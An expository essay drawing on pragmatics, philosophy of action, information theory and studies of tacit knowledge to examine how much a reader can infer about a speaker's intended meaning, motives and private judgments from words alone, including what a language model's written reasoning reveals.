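# The limits of inferring private judgment, motive and experience from language

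## What a reader tries to infer from words

People routinely try to infer things that a speaker's words don't state, such as what she privately thought, why she spoke, what mattered most to her, or what an experience was like. These are private states, meaning that others cannot observe them directly. Philosophers of language study how hearers get from a sentence to what its speaker meant. Philosophers of action study how the reasons people give relate to the reasons they act on, and psychologists test how accurate such inferences are. The subject now has a practical use in evaluating AI systems, because people often read a language model's written reasoning as a record of why the model acted as it did.

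Suppose a review of a new novel ends with "It wasn't bad." A reader may want to learn at least six things from that sentence. Its literal meaning is that the novel fell outside the range that "bad" covers. Its intended meaning is what the reviewer wanted readers to understand, perhaps that the book is passable. Her private judgment may be lower or higher than that. Her motive for writing the sentence could be kindness to a first-time author, or the need to meet a deadline. Her priorities are the weights she gives to plot, prose and originality. Two reviewers with different priorities can reach the same verdict, one because the plot makes up for clumsy prose and the other because the prose makes up for a weak plot. Finally, her experience of reading the book could have been five evenings of mild boredom or one chapter that kept her up.

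The literal meaning of "not bad" leaves a lot of room, since a superb novel is also not bad. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) asked 78 people to place short phrases on a scale between two opposite adjectives. Adding "not" moved the ratings towards the opposite adjective but never all the way to it. Ratings also varied more for negated phrases than for plain ones, and a second group of 55 people showed the same pattern. The phrases had no speaker or setting, so the spread in ratings roughly reflects the uncertainty a reader faces with only the words to go on.

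A reader can infer from the remark that the reviewer has read the novel, but not what reading it was like for her. Ninan (2014), in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference*, pointed out that "The lobster rolls are tasty" and "The lobster rolls are not tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried them, and Ninan (2020), in *The Projection Problem for Predicates of Taste*, extended the observation to verdicts on films. "Bad" is a broader word than "tasty", but a reader would ordinarily still assume that the reviewer had read the novel.

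### Saying and implying

The standard account of how hearers get beyond literal meaning comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. His *Logic and Conversation* (1975) separates what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implies by saying it. In his opening example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his new job at a bank and is told that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. With the remark about prison, the speaker has said only that the friend hasn't been there, but he may have implied that the friend is likely to give in to temptation or that the colleagues are treacherous.

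Grice argues that hearers can work out what a speaker implies because they presume that she is cooperating in the conversation. They expect her to give as much information as the occasion needs, to say only what she believes and has evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear and brief. When a remark seems to fall short of this, the hearer looks for a belief of hers that would explain it. In one of Grice's examples, a reviewer writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of a song. The obvious reason for not simply writing "sang" is that the performance was dreadful, and the reviewer knows that readers will infer this.

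"It wasn't bad" can be read the same way. "It was good" is shorter and more informative, and a reviewer who believed it could easily have written it. By avoiding it when she knows readers will notice, she implies that the book fell short of good. *Face Management and Negative Strengthening* (Gotzner and Mazzarella, 2021) describes this reasoning for phrases like "not mean", which hearers tend to place somewhere between mean and kind. The study also found that the reading shifts with the context, which is everything besides the utterance itself that bears on what the speaker meant. Sixty participants read short workplace dialogues and rated what the speaker wanted to communicate. They took a negated adjective as closer to its opposite when an employee was talking to a boss than when the boss was talking to the employee. If politeness explained this effect, it should have occurred mainly with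 softened criticism such as "not fair", as the researchers expected, but the main analysis did not find that difference. The dialogues were also invented, so the ratings show how people interpret such phrases but not whether their interpretations are correct.

An implication of this kind is weaker than a statement in two ways. The speaker can cancel it, as in "It wasn't bad. In fact, it was the best thing I read all year." It can also be indefinite. Grice concluded that when several beliefs would each make sense of a remark, the speaker implies a disjunction of them (this, or that, or the other), and that if the list is open-ended, the implication is indeterminate.

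Intended meaning is the easiest of the six targets to infer after literal meaning, and *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) explains why. It proposes that to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to form a belief, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, and his plan works better if the detective never recognises his intention. A person who tells somebody something needs the hearer to recognise her intention, so she chooses her words to make it clear.

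Even when a speaker helps, the hearer has to infer part of what she means. *Conversational Implicatures* (Unger and Buschmeier, 2025) gives an example in which Peter offers Mary coffee and she replies that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Her sentence is only partial evidence of what she means, so Peter has to add the premise that coffee is an energizing drink to conclude that she is declining it. He may also conclude, with less confidence, that she would turn down cola, and with even less that she would turn down tea. But Mary wants him to reach the conclusion about coffee and has made it easy to reach.

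Writers do not cooperate in this way when readers try to infer their other private states. Grice's analysis excludes a speaker's further purposes from what she means, so if she gives a man information to make him do something, what she wants him to do is not part of her meaning. The reviewer may have written her sentence to stay on good terms with a publisher. She would presumably prefer that readers not know this, and they can understand the sentence perfectly without suspecting it.

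The form of words doesn't settle the motive either. Gotzner and Scontras (2024), in *On the Role of Loopholes in Polite Communication*, describe three motives that researchers have proposed for saying "not happy" instead of "sad": sparing the hearer, keeping one's own language positive, and leaving oneself a loophole in case of challenge. Their data favour the loophole for negated positive adjectives. The more subjective the adjective, the more strongly people took its negation to mean the opposite (a correlation of 0.54). For negated negative adjectives, such as "not bad", the correlation was effectively zero (−0.11). The experiment therefore doesn't support the loophole as the reviewer's motive, though it looks plausible, and doesn't identify another.

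Private judgment is a partial exception. A sincere reviewer wants readers to know her opinion, so it is part of what she means and she tries to make it clear. But an insincere reviewer can use the same sentence to make readers believe she is sharing her real opinion.

### Having a reason and acting for it

Motive poses its own difficulty, in speech as in any other action, which Donald Davidson described in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; collected in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001). In Davidson's analysis, a reason consists of a favourable attitude toward some kind of action and a belief that the action in question is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. His desire and belief show what counted in favour of the action from his point of view, and in that limited sense they justify it.

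Showing that someone had a good reason for an action does not yet explain why they did it. Davidson observed that someone can have a reason for an action and perform the action, "and yet this reason ...". In his example, a driver raises his arm as he approaches a turn. He knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is the way to do it, so he has an excellent reason to raise his arm, but he might have been waving to somebody on the pavement. Further detail about how sensible it would be to signal cannot establish that he raised his arm for that reason.

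A stated reason is the one a speaker or model gives for a judgment or act, and an operative reason is the factor that produced it, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose an editor asks the reviewer why she was so mild, and she says that the plot held together. Suppose also that it did, that she believes it did, and that this would justify her verdict. She may still have been mild because she is due to share a stage with the author next month. Checking the plot would show that her stated reason is a good one, but not whether it was operative. If it was not, she may not be lying, because she may not know what her operative reason was. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that there is always a hidden fact of this sort to know.

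The same gap exists with priorities, since we can know what someone is trying to do without knowing why it matters to them. Davidson noted that if James goes to church to please his mother, we need more information to tell whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it his duty. He goes in either case, but on a Sunday when he wouldn't enjoy pleasing her, he might go only if he thought it his duty.

Davidson went further and concluded from the missing "because" that reasons explain actions by causing them. Most philosophers have since agreed, according to Capraru in *Why are people often rational?*. He thinks the argument that persuaded them is faulty, since opponents such as Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have found ways to meet Davidson's challenge without causes. Capraru accepts the causal view on other grounds. People often do what they have reason to do, and he thinks this would be a staggering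 coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions. The word "produced" in the definition of an operative reason implies the causal view. This makes little difference here, because anyone who meets the challenge must still distinguish the driver who is signalling from the driver who merely had reason to signal.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The reasons stated in it may or may not be the ones that produced the answer.

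### Three ways for an inference to fail

A reader who gets a private state wrong may have gone wrong in quite different circumstances, which people often run together.

Words may carry no information about a person's private state. If a reviewer writes "It wasn't bad" about every book she finishes, whether she loved or hated it, readers can't infer her opinion of a particular book from that sentence.

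Probably more often, the words convey some information but still fit several states of mind. Suppose someone calls dreadful books dreadful and says "It wasn't bad" only about dull or decent ones. When she says it about a book, a reader can infer that she didn't find the book dreadful, but not whether she found it dull or decent.

A reader can also misread words that carry enough information. Grice mentions that the same spots that meant nothing to him meant measles to the doctor. Someone who has followed a reviewer for ten years may know that "It wasn't bad" is her highest praise, while a newcomer takes it for indifference.

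The remedy depends on which of these has happened. The newcomer can learn how this reviewer writes, but no amount of learning will reveal her opinion in a sentence that she attaches to every book. A reader who wants her opinion has to look elsewhere, for instance at which novels she gives away. So if people in an experiment guess a speaker's state badly, that does not by itself show that the words lacked the information. The experimenters would also need to know how well the best possible reader could have done with the same words.

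A correct inference is ambiguous too, because the reader may have reached it without learning anything from the words. Every reader starts with a prior, which is what they think is likely before reading. If this reviewer finds nine novels in ten mediocre, someone who always guesses "mediocre" without reading her reviews will be right nine times in ten.

### The thesis

The claim worth testing is that when two different private states would produce the same words in the same context, a reader cannot tell from those words which state produced them. This is much narrower than the claim that nobody can know another person's mind.

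A reader has the words, the context and a prior. If all three are the same in two cases where the speaker's private state differs, the reader will reach the same conclusion in both. If that conclusion names a single state, it will be wrong in at least one case. This is close to a truism, and it applies to any reader, however skilled, human or machine. Only evidence about actual speakers can show how often such cases occur.

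If two states can both produce "It wasn't bad" but one produces it far more often, the words favour that one, by an amount that information theory can bound. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) gives a modest example. Of 527 responses that evaluated something in the form under study, 35 used negation as a politeness strategy, most often in scenarios where the rating was zero or one heart. A polite "not" is therefore some evidence of a low opinion, and a model of how polite speakers choose their words can turn this tendency into odds.

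Speakers also reveal things they never meant to convey. A spontaneous frown is a sign of displeasure whether or not the person wants anyone to know, and words can work in the same way. Grice describes a man who, when asked whether something is true, says that it is, adds that it is certain, and then gives a lot of evidence. A hearer who thinks the man didn't plan to say so much may begin to doubt that he is as sure as he claims. This is consistent with the thesis, because a man who was sure would probably have said less.

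Finally, context can resolve ambiguity in the words. In Grice's example, someone who shouts for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. People use the same word to ask for either kind, but seldom in the same situation, which is why the thesis has to hold the context fixed. But more context can also make a reader less certain. If he learns that the reviewer's editor cuts every harsh sentence, he has good reason to think that she would have published "It wasn't bad" about a book she hated, so he knows less about her opinion than he thought he did. He could write and ask her, which often works. But Grice noticed that in the hardest cases, such as when a philosopher is asked to explain an obscure passage of his own, the answer does not rest on memory and is "more like a decision" about how to take the words.

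## How much words can reveal about what was meant

Information theory can measure how much a speaker's words leave open about what the speaker meant. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) uses it to prove an upper limit on how often any reader can recover the intended meaning from the words alone. The limit is the same for a person and for the largest language model because it depends only on how people use the words. The result applies to intended meaning, which speakers usually try to make clear. Extending it to motives and private judgments requires a further argument.

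### Earlier arguments about text and meaning

The result belongs to a debate about whether a system that learns only from text can learn what the text means. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that it cannot. They defined meaning as the relation between linguistic forms, such as marks on a page, and the communicative intents that people use those forms to convey. Under this definition, understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A system trained only on text is given the forms without the intents, and they argued that it has no way to learn the intents from the forms alone.

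In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. As long as A wants small talk, she may not notice. When she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can only reuse something B once said in reply to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

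The argument assumes that the octopus gets only form. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from dialogues with a record of whether each message succeeded. They denied that more text would help, because people always have new things to say and an octopus without meaning would need to memorise infinitely many replies. This reason is less convincing, since a statistical learner can generalise to new sentences, as the octopus itself does to some extent. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, thought it premature to rule out understanding in future models. They did not find it obvious that such models could achieve it, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not. The assumption that a system gets only form also fits current systems less well than those of 2020. As Cheng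 and Cotterell point out, developers now routinely train the most capable models on human preference judgments as well as text.

Another objection to the octopus argument was that some text contains clues to its own meaning. Programmers write tests into their code, such as a line asserting that x equals 3, and most of what they assert is true. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) turned this objection into a mathematical question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. In their setup, a learner can ask an oracle whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and must build a representation of each expression from a finite number of answers. For every context where two expressions can both occur, it must then be possible to tell from their representations, without the oracle, whether they have the same value.

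The learner can succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. For a given expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals the expression, and records the position of the first match. "2+6" and "8" receive the same number because their first match is the same string.

But Merrill and colleagues also constructed a family of languages on which every learner fails. Each language has a hidden number, and its programs check whether a number n is smaller. The hidden number may be infinite, in which case the check is always true. If a learner has tried values of n up to a million and the check was true every time, the hidden number could be infinite or a million and one. The oracle would have given the same answers in both cases. A reader faces the same problem when two private states produce the same words.

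This proof sets a demanding standard, because a learner fails if it makes one mistake in any context. If n has a fixed upper limit, the learner can find the hidden number quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues also said they had proved nothing about natural languages, although they thought a similar result likely. A follow-up, *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), proved that natural language does not satisfy the condition that guarantees success, because swapping two names for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true. "Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly" may be true while the same sentence about Clark Kent, who is the same man, is false. This result removes the guarantee but doesn't show that a learner must fail.

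The 2026 theorem puts a limit on how often a reader who knows the language well will misunderstand an ordinary remark, which neither argument establishes.

### What the words leave open

Cheng and Cotterell model a single exchange in which a speaker in a context C intends to convey a meaning M and produces an utterance U. A listener then guesses M. The context affects both what the speaker wants to convey and how she says it, since she can leave out what the situation makes clear. The listener usually knows the context too, but the theorem is about a reader who has only U. Each combination of meaning, context and utterance has a probability that reflects how often it occurs across a community of speakers.

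Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely possibilities has two. The entropy of M is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the meaning that occurs. It is smaller when the odds are uneven. If a reader knows that the reviewer finds nine novels in ten mediocre and the tenth good, only about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain before the reader sees the review. Low entropy also helps a lawyer who fills in a blanked-out contract term from knowing what such contracts usually contain.

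The conditional entropy H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning M that remains after someone reads the utterance U. The mutual information, I(M;U) = H(M) − H(M|U), is the average number of bits by which reading the utterance reduces uncertainty about the meaning.

Cheng and Cotterell divide the remaining uncertainty into two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

A reader who has the words U but not the context C is left with uncertainty H(M|U) about the meaning M. It follows from the definitions that, for any language, H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U). The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for a listener who has both the words and the context. It is assumed to be generally small, because people usually understand each other. The second term is how much the context reduces uncertainty for someone who already has the words.

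There are reasons to expect I(M;C|U) to be large. *Ambiguity in language networks* (2014) sets out an argument that spelling out what the context already makes clear is inefficient, so an efficient language will look ambiguous when its sentences are read out of context. For example, "ruler" is ambiguous on its own, but not in a sentence about borrowing one at school. Consistent with this argument, Pimentel, Hall Maudslay and colleagues (2020), in *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context*, found that in all 18 languages they studied, words with more varied meanings tended to occur where the surrounding text made the word easier to predict. Their measure of ambiguity was rough, since it came from a language model's internal representations. In English, it had a correlation of 0.40 with the number of senses listed in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

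An invented example shows how the equation works. A critic writes two columns, one on the month's disappointments and one on its best books. She gives four verdicts equally often but uses only two phrases to express them. In the disappointments column, "What a triumph" is sarcastic.

| Column | "It wasn't bad" | "What a triumph" |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointments | dull | dreadful |
| Best books | decent | superb |

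Before reading anything, a reader faces four possible verdicts, or two bits of uncertainty. Seeing "It wasn't bad" on a book jacket lets him rule out dreadful and superb, which leaves one bit. If he also learns which column the sentence came from, he knows the verdict for certain. In this language, H(M|U) is one bit and H(M|U,C) is zero, and the difference is the one bit supplied by context, I(M;C|U). The column name alone would not have been enough, since each column contains two verdicts.

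### A ceiling for every reader

The best that a reader of the book jacket can do is choose between two equally likely verdicts and be right half the time. In a real language nobody has a complete table of phrases, verdicts and contexts, so nobody can work out the best possible accuracy so directly. Cheng and Cotterell instead use Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects the remaining uncertainty to the probability of a mistake. If q is the probability that the reader guesses wrong and |M| is the number of possible meanings, then

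H(M|U) ≤ H₂(q) + q × log₂(|M| − 1)

where H₂(q) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability q. *Quantum information theory* gives a short proof. Imagine telling the reader whatever he needs to get from his guess to the truth. He first needs to know whether the guess was right, which takes at most H₂(q) bits on average. If it was wrong, he needs to know which of the other meanings was correct. That takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits, and it happens only a fraction q of the time. Together these facts tell him the meaning, so they must amount to at least the uncertainty he had left.

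For the critic's two phrases, H(M|U) is one bit and |M| is four. The smallest q that satisfies the inequality is about 0.19, so the bound permits an accuracy of up to about 81%, while the best possible reader is right only 50% of the time. The two figures differ because the bound depends on the amount of uncertainty but not on how it is distributed among the verdicts. Another critic might use four phrases, each of which means one verdict 81% of the time and each of the other three about 6% of the time. Her phrases also leave about one bit of uncertainty, but her readers could be right 81% of the time.

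*Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states the inequality as an exact maximum, so nobody can lower the ceiling without further facts about the language. For the first critic, one such fact is that each of her phrases has only two possible meanings. Anyone who knows this can apply Fano's inequality to those two meanings, which lowers the ceiling to 50%. Without that knowledge, the ceiling is 81%, which is a limit on how well her readers can do and not a forecast of how well they will do.

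A language model converts words into lists of numbers, and a decoder guesses from those numbers. Fano's bound still limits how accurate the guess can be, because processing evidence cannot increase the information it carries about its source. This principle is called the data-processing inequality, and *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) describes it as the typical first step in using the bound. If a dull book and a decent one both lead the critic to write "It wasn't bad", the model receives the same sentence and computes the same numbers in both cases.

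This is why a larger model or corpus cannot get past the ceiling. Training can bring a model's guesses closer to the best possible ones by teaching it how often critics use a phrase for each verdict, but the ceiling is the limit for a reader who already knows those frequencies. To do better, the model needs to know which column the sentence appeared in.

A chatbot often has some of that information, since its input usually includes the earlier conversation. In this model, that conversation is part of the context, so a chatbot that reads all of it can exceed the ceiling for the last sentence alone. Cheng and Cotterell leave the limits for readers with added context to future work.

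### How close readers came

Cheng and Cotterell tested their bounds on artificial languages, Mandarin subtitles and descriptions of colours. The experiments are more useful for showing how far actual readers fall short of the ceiling, and how hard it is to calculate one for real speech, than for testing Fano's inequality, which is a theorem and can't be refuted by experiment. If a reader had scored above the ceiling, the estimate of the uncertainty would probably have been wrong.

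The first six artificial languages each had ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each stood for one meaning. The other five changed their meaning with the context and conveyed nothing about the meaning without it. The languages differed in how often each kind of symbol appeared, ranging from one whose symbols gave no information on their own to one whose symbols identified the meaning completely. Small neural networks were then trained to guess the meaning from the symbol, and in every language the best network stayed below the ceiling.

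Because the rules of these languages are known exactly, we can also calculate a perfect reader's accuracy. In the language where six symbols in ten are unambiguous, a perfect reader gets those six right and guesses the rest correctly one time in ten, for an accuracy of 64%. Fano's upper bound on accuracy is about 80%, so a reader can fall well below the bound and still be doing as well as possible.

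The first test on natural language used Mandarin, in which speakers can drop a pronoun when the listener can infer it. For example, someone asking a dinner companion for chewing gum can leave out the "you". Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 lines from Chinese television subtitles, each with exactly one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of the lines. The task was to identify which of twelve pronouns the speaker meant. Copying the pronoun when it was stated and choosing "I" when it was dropped gave the right answer 85% of the time.

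Six language models did little better than this rule. Three of them had also been trained on images, which made little difference, but none of the six was given pictures from the programmes. No model reached the ceiling, which Cheng and Cotterell give as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another, perhaps because of rounding.

That ceiling may not apply to the models, because it appears to count only thirteen possible utterances (the twelve pronouns and a missing pronoun), whereas the models read whole sentences. The rest of a sentence can reveal the pronoun, as "am" does in "am hungry". A good enough reader of whole sentences could therefore score above 0.94 without contradicting the theorem. The experiment gives better evidence about the models, which recovered few of the dropped pronouns despite extensive training. Cheng and Cotterell suspect that television viewers rely on the picture and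 the social situation, but they could not test this because their data included neither.

The colour experiment used a game that Monroe and colleagues ran in 2017. Two players see the same three colour chips, the speaker describes one of them, and the listener clicks on the chip he thinks she means. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly. They had the models infer the colour from descriptions such as "Darkish red" without seeing the chips. Guessing the exact colour from a continuous range is hopeless, so they counted a guess as correct if it fell within a set distance of the target. On a scale where each of three colour dimensions runs from 0 to 1, they put the highest achievable accuracy at 70% for guesses within 0.2 of the target, and all six models scored below that.

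To calculate a ceiling for colours, Cheng and Cotterell had to turn the problem into one with a finite number of answers. They chose reference colours spaced at least twice the permitted distance apart and asked how often a reader could identify the one nearest the target. Scarlett and Cevher use the same method for cases in which the true value is itself a reference point, so a guess close enough to the true value is always nearest to the right reference point. But a real colour chip may lie near the boundary between two reference colours, so a guess could be within the permitted distance and still fall on the wrong side. Cheng and Cotterell overlook this possibility in their proof.

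They also had to estimate how much uncertainty the descriptions left, because people can describe colours in endless ways and most descriptions are rare. They used a classifier's average error, but a poor classifier would make the descriptions seem vaguer than they are and so set the ceiling too low. For both reasons, the 70% is better read as an estimate than a proven limit.

The largest of the six models had 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Cheng and Cotterell lacked the computing resources for larger ones and think it plausible that the best current models would come closer to the ceilings. The six models' scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a leading model would do.

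The colour game also shows that how much a word reveals depends on how precise an answer the reader wants. "Purple" distinguishes purple from green but not one shade of purple from another. Similarly, "It wasn't bad" may be enough to decide whether to avoid a book, but not whether it deserves three stars or four.

### From intended meaning to private states

The theorem limits what a reader can learn about the meaning a speaker intends. It may also limit what he can learn about her private judgment or motive, depending on how that judgment or motive affects her words.

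If, in a given context, a private state affects a speaker's words only through what she means to say, the words cannot carry more information about the state than her intended meaning does. This follows from the data-processing inequality. For example, if a critic wants readers to think every book passable, whatever her own opinion, her intended meaning is the same for every book and reveals nothing about what she thought. Something similar happens when a speaker leaves part of an experience out of what she means to say because she cannot put it into words.

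The words can reveal more than this if the private state also affects her phrasing or tone. Suppose the same critic likes half the books she reviews. When she liked a book, she writes "It wasn't bad" nine times out of ten and "It was not bad" otherwise. When she disliked it, the proportions are reversed. Both sentences mean the same thing and she doesn't want to share her opinion, but a reader who has noticed the habit can guess her opinion correctly nine times out of ten. His uncertainty falls from one bit to about 0.47. Grice's speaker who insists too much on his certainty gives himself away similarly. A private state can therefore be easier to infer than the intended meaning would suggest, so a limit on recovering meaning does not automatically apply to motives and judgments. Fano's inequality still limits guesses about the private state, but the relevant quantity is H(S|U), the uncertainty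 about the state S that remains given the words U, rather than the uncertainty about the meaning.

This argument works only if the context stays fixed. A critic on a deadline might enjoy books less and also write shorter sentences. Short sentences would then be a sign of dislike across all her reviews, even if disliking a book never made her sentences shorter.

### One turn and an average

Cheng and Cotterell consider only a single utterance. If a reader asks the speaker what she meant, her reply adds new words that the ceiling for the first sentence doesn't cover.

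They also assume that speaker and listener share the same context, which they acknowledge is often untrue. Their claim that context resolves most of the remaining uncertainty depends on this assumption, although the limit on what a reader can learn from the words alone does not. A listener who is mistaken about the situation can misunderstand even an ordinary sentence. Their data cannot show how often this happens, because they kept only the successful rounds of the colour game and, for the subtitles, assumed that Chinese speakers recover dropped pronouns with little difficulty.

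Finally, the ceiling describes an average over a whole language, so it can be far from the truth about a particular sentence. If the Mandarin ceiling comes from the pronouns alone, it implies an average uncertainty of between 0.5 and 0.6 bits per line. But in about four-fifths of the lines the speaker states the pronoun, leaving nothing to guess. In the rest, the uncertainty is between 2.6 and 3 bits, about the same as choosing among six to eight equally likely pronouns.

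## Experiences and judgments that resist being put into words

A reviewer may be sure that a novel is lifeless and still be unable to say what makes it so. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called this kind of knowledge tacit. One of his examples was recognising faces. Most people can find a friend in a crowd, but few could describe her well enough for a stranger to find her. If Polanyi was right, even an honest speaker who is eager to explain her judgment will leave out part of what produced it.

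### What nobody has written down and what nobody can

People also leave out things that they could say. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished knowledge that happens to be unwritten from knowledge that resists writing. An expert may keep a trick secret, or skip a step because she has forgotten that beginners don't know it. A good questioner can often recover the missing step. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, describe interviews in which a questioner asks a creative writing expert about each step she passes over, and stops when further questions would only lead her to make up reasons. They trained a small language model on about 100 of the resulting explanations. Its predictions became more sensitive to the constraints on a literary passage, while its predictions on factual material did not change significantly. This is weak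 evidence, since the literary test had only 20 items and the p-value of 0.041 came from a one-sided test. The test also can't show whether the explanations match how the expert reached her decisions.

Some knowledge that is hard to put into writing is bodily, like a cyclist's sense of balance. Collins called another kind collective, because a group holds it and newcomers acquire it by taking part. He and the philosopher Martin Kusch gave the example of writing a genuine love letter. No one can write a fixed rule for doing this, because people keep changing what they would accept as genuine.

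Writing more rules may not help when knowledge is hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which food-safety inspectors applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work, rather than getting more rules, brought their judgments closer together.

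### Predicting taste with and without written criteria

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of a group's taste written criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million existing judgments of them, and turned these into 42 prediction tasks in coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour. The tasks include predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and which short stories Reddit users upvoted. Only about 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes. The rest are totals, such as the number of likes on a tweet.

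They compared three predictors. The first used only programs, which can check, for example, whether a software patch passes its tests. The second added a language model's scores of each text against written criteria, such as "every inference warranted, no jumps" for a mathematical answer. The third was a language model with eight billion parameters, which they trained directly on the texts and verdicts. They trained it with and without the criteria scores and kept whichever version did better.

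A predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The articulability gap is the trained model's score minus the score for the written criteria. Because some tasks are more predictable than others, Spangher and colleagues also calculate a share:

share recovered by written criteria = (criteria score − 0.5) / (trained model's score − 0.5)

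For votes on Reddit stories, the programs scored 0.609, the written criteria 0.665 and the trained model 0.792. The written criteria scored 0.127 below the trained model. Counting only the part of each score above 0.5, the written criteria recovered 57% of what the trained model could predict, and the programs alone recovered 37%.

The data-processing inequality implies that, in theory, the trained model should score at least as high as the criteria, which only summarize the examples it learned from. But it scored slightly below the programs or the criteria on two tasks, so its score is only an estimate of how much could be predicted.

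### Estimating the criteria nobody found

A gap could simply mean that nobody had looked hard enough for criteria. The researchers used four automated search methods and drew on 53,413 criteria from published rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They then estimated what they had missed with capture-recapture, a technique that ecologists use to count animals. An ecologist tags a catch of fish, releases them, and sees how many of the next catch already have tags. If nearly all of them do, there can't be many untagged fish left. In the same way, if a new round of searching mostly turns up criteria that earlier rounds had found, few remain. The estimate is

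value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is how much the last round improved the score and μ is the proportion of that round's suggestions that were new. If the last round added 0.01 and 40% of its suggestions were new, the criteria still to be found should add at most about 0.007.

The estimate assumes that searches find the most useful criteria first, so one rare but valuable criterion could make it wrong. To check it, Spangher and colleagues cut seven searches short at 30 different points, and the later improvement stayed within the estimate every time. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668. More criteria of that sort would leave most of the gap open.

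The estimate is less reassuring for some other tasks, where it exceeds the gap. For predicting which press releases journalists picked up, undiscovered criteria could add as much as 0.130, while the gap was only 0.025. The estimate is also larger than the gap for conference spotlights, the BBC's most-read articles and a comedy show's favourite hashtag jokes. The paper's claim that undiscovered criteria have minimal effects across all tasks is too strong, because its appendix gives the estimate for only ten tasks and treats several of those gaps as unresolved.

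### Results by field

The gap figures use 28 of the 42 tasks because the other 14 lacked a usable trained model or other necessary scores. The table gives the median share for each field, calculated from the scores in the appendix. A share of 100% means that the programs or written criteria did at least as well as the trained model.

| Field | Tasks | Median share recovered by written criteria | Range across tasks |
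|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 92% | 72–100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68–95% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68–96% |
| Creative writing | 5 | 66% | 27–100% |
| Academia | 3 | 61% | 58–64% |

The lowest figure, 27%, comes from predicting which posts moderators removed from four writing forums. Spangher and colleagues note that combining the forums makes the written criteria look worse than they are within each one.

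The paper's introduction describes humour in two ways that seem to conflict. It groups humour with creative writing and peer review, where written criteria recover only 61% to 85% of the predictable preference, and then calls humour "highly articulable". Both descriptions appear because humour's median is 85%, at the top of that range and about one point below law, which the introduction puts in the more articulable group. "Highly articulable" is the better description. But one of the strongest criteria for votes on jokes was "virality/shareability", which a judge applies by guessing how popular a joke will be. A judge could do this well without being able to say why the joke is funny.

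The gap also tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. Written criteria did best at predicting choices that editors or juries made from a pool, and worst at predicting the combined votes of a crowd. In academia, they recovered 64% of what the trained model could predict about spotlight selections, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. They matched the trained model on a curated list of the year's best very short fiction, but recovered 57% for votes on Reddit stories.

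This is what we would expect from Collins's idea of collective knowledge. However, crowds and juries differ in more than size. Votes and citations also depend on what people happened to see, and nobody tested the same task with increasing numbers of judges.

### Whether the gap is tacit knowledge

Some ordinary explanations don't seem to explain the gap. Improving the wording of every criterion added at most 0.05 to a score, and a perfect judge would have added at most about 0.03. Other ways of combining the criteria made no difference, so the trained model's advantage did not come just from combining the same criteria better.

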